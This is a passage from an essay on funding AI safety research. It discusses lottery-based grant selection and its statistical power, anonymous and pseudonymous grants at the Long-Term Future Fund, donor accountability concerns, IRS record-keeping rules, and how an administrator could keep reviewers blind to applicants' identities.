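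Alignment funders are much smaller. If UK AISI had chosen 30 of its 60 projects by lot and 30 by ranking, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 0.84 standard deviations or more. The plausible loss from a lottery is closer to the 0.25 in the earlier example. Detecting that would take about 670 funded grants, and the LTFF made about 820 in its whole existence.

Even those numbers hold only if the results roughly follow a bell curve. If one grant in 50 is a major success and the rest achieve little, 132 grants would produce two or three major successes on average, and none about 7% of the time. A single lucky grant could easily make the worse method look better in a trial of that size.

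Stafford and colleagues suggest a "shadow experiment", in which a funder makes its decisions as usual and then calculates what a lottery would have done with the same proposals. Suppose 30 of a fund's 100 fundable plans came from newcomers, and the managers funded ten plans, only one of them from a newcomer. A lottery would have funded three newcomers on average, and one or none about 14% of the time. A single round like this wouldn't prove that the managers were biased, but several would be strong evidence that they were. The calculation takes almost no work, but it can't show how a lottery would change who applies or how good the research would be.

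A real lottery could also help show whether researchers without credentials do worse than others with the same funding, which the LTFF's records have left open. When managers choose the grantees, an applicant without a degree usually needs something else to compensate, such as a strong reference, so comparing grantees with and without degrees is misleading. A masked draw removes that problem, because the reviewers don't see applicants' degrees and the draw is random. The fund would only need to record everyone's credentials beforehand and have experts rate the later work blind. With 20 grantees without degrees and 40 with them, a fund could detect only a very large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations. To detect a smaller one, several funds would have to run their draws in the same way and pool the results.

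## How far a funder can let a researcher stay anonymous

How much anonymity a researcher can have depends on whether they want to hide from reviewers, the public or the funder. Even in the Austrian lottery, the fund's staff knew who had applied, because somebody has to know where the money is going.

### Whom researchers want to hide from

People who fear bias mainly want to hide their identity from reviewers. The nurse might worry that a manager will stop reading at the word "nurse". Once the fund has scored her plan, she has little reason to stay anonymous, and may want the grant on her CV.

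Other people don't mind the reviewers knowing who they are but want to stay anonymous to the public. A professor in an unsympathetic department might accept a grant only if the department never hears of it. Someone who has been harassed online may not want their name and income on a searchable page. A researcher who has found a way around an AI company's safeguards may want secrecy until the company fixes them, which would mean hiding the project's description as well as their name.

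A foreign student might fear that a public record of outside income will cause visa trouble. Keeping the grant quiet won't help if the visa forbids the work, so the funder should check whether the visa allows it before paying.

A few researchers may want to hide their identity from the funder too, perhaps because they don't trust it to keep a secret or expect its managers to dislike them. Somebody with a history of fraud would want this too, which is a good reason for the funder to refuse.

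### Grants without a public name

The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) made its first anonymous grant, of up to $40,000, to a doctoral student in technical AI safety. The student's university paid them too little to afford a new laptop, and the student strongly preferred not to be named in a public report. All the fund's managers approved the grant, and none had a conflict of interest. Donors couldn't check this, so the fund asked Rohin Shah, a well-known safety researcher with no ties to it, to review the grant. Shah thought it clearly deserved funding, though the student might leave safety research after graduating.

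In 2021 EA Funds, the programme that ran the LTFF, let all applicants opt out of public reports after several people said the reports put them off applying. One manager sympathised with applicants who worried about future jobs, or who needed money for mental health support and didn't want that widely known. Opting out would very rarely hurt an individual's chances of funding, but might slightly hurt an established organisation's.

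If EA Funds was uncomfortable making a grant privately, it could ask to forward the application to private donors, whose grants "needn't involve public reporting", according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021). In late 2021 the LTFF referred two grants, worth $110,000 in total, for a reason other than privacy. It doubted whether a charity could pay for such open-ended work, and it named both recipients publicly.

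Readers can sometimes work out who a grantee is even when the fund leaves out the name. One write-up of an anonymous grantee in the May 2021 report includes enough about the person's studies to narrow down who it is, even though the fund showed grantees its write-ups before publishing them. A fund could ask an outsider to try to identify each anonymous grantee from the draft.

Manifund publishes every grant, including the names of the regrantor and recipient, the amount and the regrantor's reasons. It argues that this invites useful feedback, holds regrantors accountable and lets them build a track record. It recommends other funders for grants that are unsuitable for publication, and suggests the LTFF first, which has since closed.

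*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the LTFF's successor as "transparent by default", with exceptions for work that needs privacy. That wording may not cover a researcher whose work is harmless but whose employer would object.

### What donors objected to

Some donors disliked the 2021 policy from the start, and more complained after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. One feared donations would vanish into "mysterious black holes". Another said the managers could, for all anyone knew, be funding their friends. A third pointed out that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate, recommended these funds to "most people", who cannot judge whether the managers are trustworthy.

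EA Funds staff replied that the vast majority of projects did not opt out, that trustees oversaw large grants, and that people who didn't trust the managers' judgement should probably give elsewhere. The programme's head also said that it referred private grants to private funders, so that donors wouldn't pay for projects they couldn't see. Later, at least, the LTFF also funded some private grants itself. In the 11 months to March 2024, it listed 25 grants without names, worth $790,251, and left out another 13, worth $529,819, as Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report. It referred at least two to other funders.

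One donor asked for a way to fund only public grants. A manager answered that other donors' money would then cover the private ones. If a fund makes $900,000 of public grants and $100,000 of private ones, donors could restrict up to $900,000 to public grants without changing any of the fund's decisions. The restriction might make a donor feel better without making the fund more accountable.

Another donor suggested publishing totals for each type of private grant, such as $100,000 for mental health. The Transformative AI Fund plans similar reports, which will include private grants in breakdowns by subject and size. Totals would show donors what kind of work they are paying for, but not whether a manager's friend received the money. Evaluators may be anonymous too. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, three of the twelve evaluators chose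 not to be named. If neither the evaluator nor the grantee is publicly named, outsiders can't check whether the two have a conflict of interest, such as being married.

An independent auditor could check the grantees' names against the fund managers' declared conflicts of interest and publish only the number of problems found. If each check took an hour, the LTFF's 38 unnamed or unreported grants would have taken about a week.

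Linch Zhang, who had approved an anonymous grant, turned slightly against such grants in the same 2024 report. Zhang thought the LTFF had meant them for sensitive personal matters and, less often, for dangerous information, but suspected that some grantees just found it annoying to have a publicly known funder. Another manager disagreed. A fund could reasonably ask why a grantee wants anonymity and keep the answer confidential.

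### What a US funder has to know

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) expects a charity that gives money to individuals to record each recipient's name and address, the amount, the purpose and how it chose the recipient (*Rev. Rul. 56-304*, 1956). The charity should also record any relationship between the recipient and its officers, trustees or major donors, and be able to justify each payment if the IRS asks. It can't do this if it has only an invented name and a cryptocurrency address. US law also bars payments to people on the government's sanctions lists, and checking those lists requires a legal name.

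Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, face stricter rules. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*, a foundation that pays individuals for study, travel or similar purposes must get the IRS to approve its selection procedure in advance. The procedure must be objective and nondiscriminatory, and the people who choose the recipients must not stand to benefit privately. The foundation must also show that it will supervise the grants.

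Scores from reviewers who don't know the applicants' names would be good evidence that a foundation chose objectively. But those reviewers can't tell whether they are about to fund a relative, so someone who knows the names has to check.

A foundation can avoid learning who the researchers are by giving the money to another organisation and letting it choose them. The IRS doesn't treat this as the foundation's own grant to an individual, as long as the other organisation chooses independently and the foundation hasn't earmarked the money for a named person. The foundation couldn't use this route to pay a particular pseudonymous blogger, because it would still be choosing the recipient. The other organisation would still need to know whom it was paying.

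Organisations have less privacy than individuals. A US charity that gives another US organisation more than $5,000 in a year must list that organisation's full legal name and address on its public tax return. A researcher who receives a grant through a fiscal sponsor may therefore not be named in the filing, since the charity would list the sponsor.

### Misconduct and harmful work

A funder also needs to know things about applicants that no plan would reveal. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch Zhang, 2023) describes anonymised cases from the LTFF and elsewhere. One applicant had received an earlier research grant, produced no results and never explained why. Other applicants prompted concerns about their own integrity, and Zhang's examples of such concerns include credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, broken contracts and harm to colleagues.

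These checks can also do damage. Zhang once started looking into minor worries about an applicant, then learned that another funder had already paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. As far as Zhang could later tell, none of the worries came true. If the other funder had been as cautious, a good project might not have been funded.

Much of this information comes from other grantmakers. By 2023 the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been sharing information semi-systematically for about a year, although data protection made this hard for most applications. An applicant who wants to be kept secret from other funders makes these checks much harder, and could collect two grants for the same work.

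One commenter on Zhang's post thought funders should either publish serious accusations or drop them, instead of passing them around in private. The commenter also questioned large grants to anonymous people, because the public can't find out if such a grant fails. Publishing accusations based on weak evidence would be cruel, but applicants can't answer rumours they never hear, so a funder should tell them about any allegation that might lose them the grant and let them reply.

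Reviewers can often judge whether a plan is dangerous without knowing who wrote it, but the danger of some work also depends on who does it. Zhang and colleagues describe a $17,000 grant to an anonymous researcher who was looking for security weaknesses in new biotechnology. Zhang, the main evaluator, consulted an academic in the field and then a biosecurity researcher outside academia. Both supported the approach and thought the applicant suited to it, and advisers noted the applicant's unusually strong security mindset. This mattered because a careless person could have caused a disaster with the same plan. The people assessing the risk therefore needed to know about the researcher, even though the public didn't need a name.

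### Splitting the work between reviewers and an administrator

In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers only recommended grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism then checked whether each grant fitted its charitable purposes and was practical to pay. A fund could extend this division of work so that the people judging the research never need to know the researcher's legal name.

As in the sequence modelled on Hubble's, reviewers would first read a plan without the applicant's name, and a non-voting administrator would handle conflicts of interest. The administrator would keep a file with each applicant's legal name, address, employer, other funding and any pseudonyms. Each reviewer would give the administrator a list of relatives, housemates, close friends, business partners and recent collaborators. The administrator would check these lists against the applicants' names and keep reviewers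 from assessing anyone they had listed.

Once the reviewers had chosen the likely winners, the administrator would verify those applicants' identities, check the sanctions lists and, with permission, ask other funders about misconduct. If the administrator found something serious, a trustee should decide what to do, so that one employee can't quietly veto a grant. For dangerous work, the administrator could show the applicant's file to a single outside expert. The reviewers could learn the names after scoring, as Hubble's panels do, or not at all if the applicant had a good reason to stay anonymous.

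This system only catches the friendships that reviewers declare. If Habryka had left his housemate Connor Flexman off such a list, he might have scored Flexman's plan without knowing whose it was. The friendship couldn't have influenced him then, but outsiders who found out later might not believe that. If he had recognised the plan from its subject or style and kept quiet, masking would have made things worse, because none of the other reviewers would have known to object. The system would also miss a connection between two people who know each other only by their forum names, unless both had given those names to the administrator.

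The administrator can't find misconduct that nobody has reported, or tell whether an applicant stole the idea from a friend. The files would also be an attractive target for hackers, since they would link every anonymous applicant to a legal name. Deleting the files of rejected applicants would reduce this risk, but IRS examiners may sample those applications when they audit a private foundation.

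### Researchers with a persistent pseudonym

A persistent pseudonym carries a track record and gives its owner a reputation to protect. Faking a result could destroy a reputation that took three years to build, while someone with a week-old account could just open another. Someone disgraced under one pseudonym can also start again under a new one, so funders should give little weight to a short, clean record.

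The LTFF has funded at least one researcher publicly under a pseudonym. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists a three-month grant of $14,125 to "Gurkenglas" for a tool to show what the parts of a neural network do. Gurkenglas planned to work out which inputs produce the same response in a neuron, and to detect groups of neurons that work as a unit. Adam Gleave, the manager who assessed the grant, thought the approach was novel and somewhat speculative, but interesting enough to fund and to renew if the results were promising.

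Gleave's write-up of Gurkenglas's application discusses only the idea, while for some other applicants in the same report Gleave mentions a first-class degree, published papers or praise from experts. Gleave may have known more about Gurkenglas, since a fund would naturally leave personal details out of such a listing. The case is still good evidence that a pseudonym needn't stop a funder from taking research seriously, but it isn't evidence that the research succeeded.

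Before crediting an applicant with a pseudonym's work, the administrator has to check that the applicant controls the pseudonym's account. The simplest way is to send the applicant a random code and ask them to send it back in a private message from the account. Posting the code publicly would work too, but could reveal that the account's owner had applied for money. If the researcher has long published a cryptographic public key, they can instead sign the code with the matching private key, and the administrator can verify the signature.

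These methods prove who controls the account now, but they don't prove who wrote the old posts. The applicant could have bought the account or shared it with a more talented friend. To check authorship, the fund could call the applicant, with the camera off if necessary, and ask about an old experiment. Someone who ran it should be able to explain what they tried first and why they abandoned it, even if none of that appeared in the post.

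The administrator could then give reviewers the pseudonym and the past work done under it at the second stage, but not the legal name. Reviewers shouldn't see the pseudonym during the first reading, because a famous one could sway them just as a famous name does. If the researcher wins a grant, the fund can publish it under the pseudonym, as the LTFF did with Gurkenglas. Donors can then follow the researcher's later posts, which they can't do when the fund lists the recipient only as "Anonymous".
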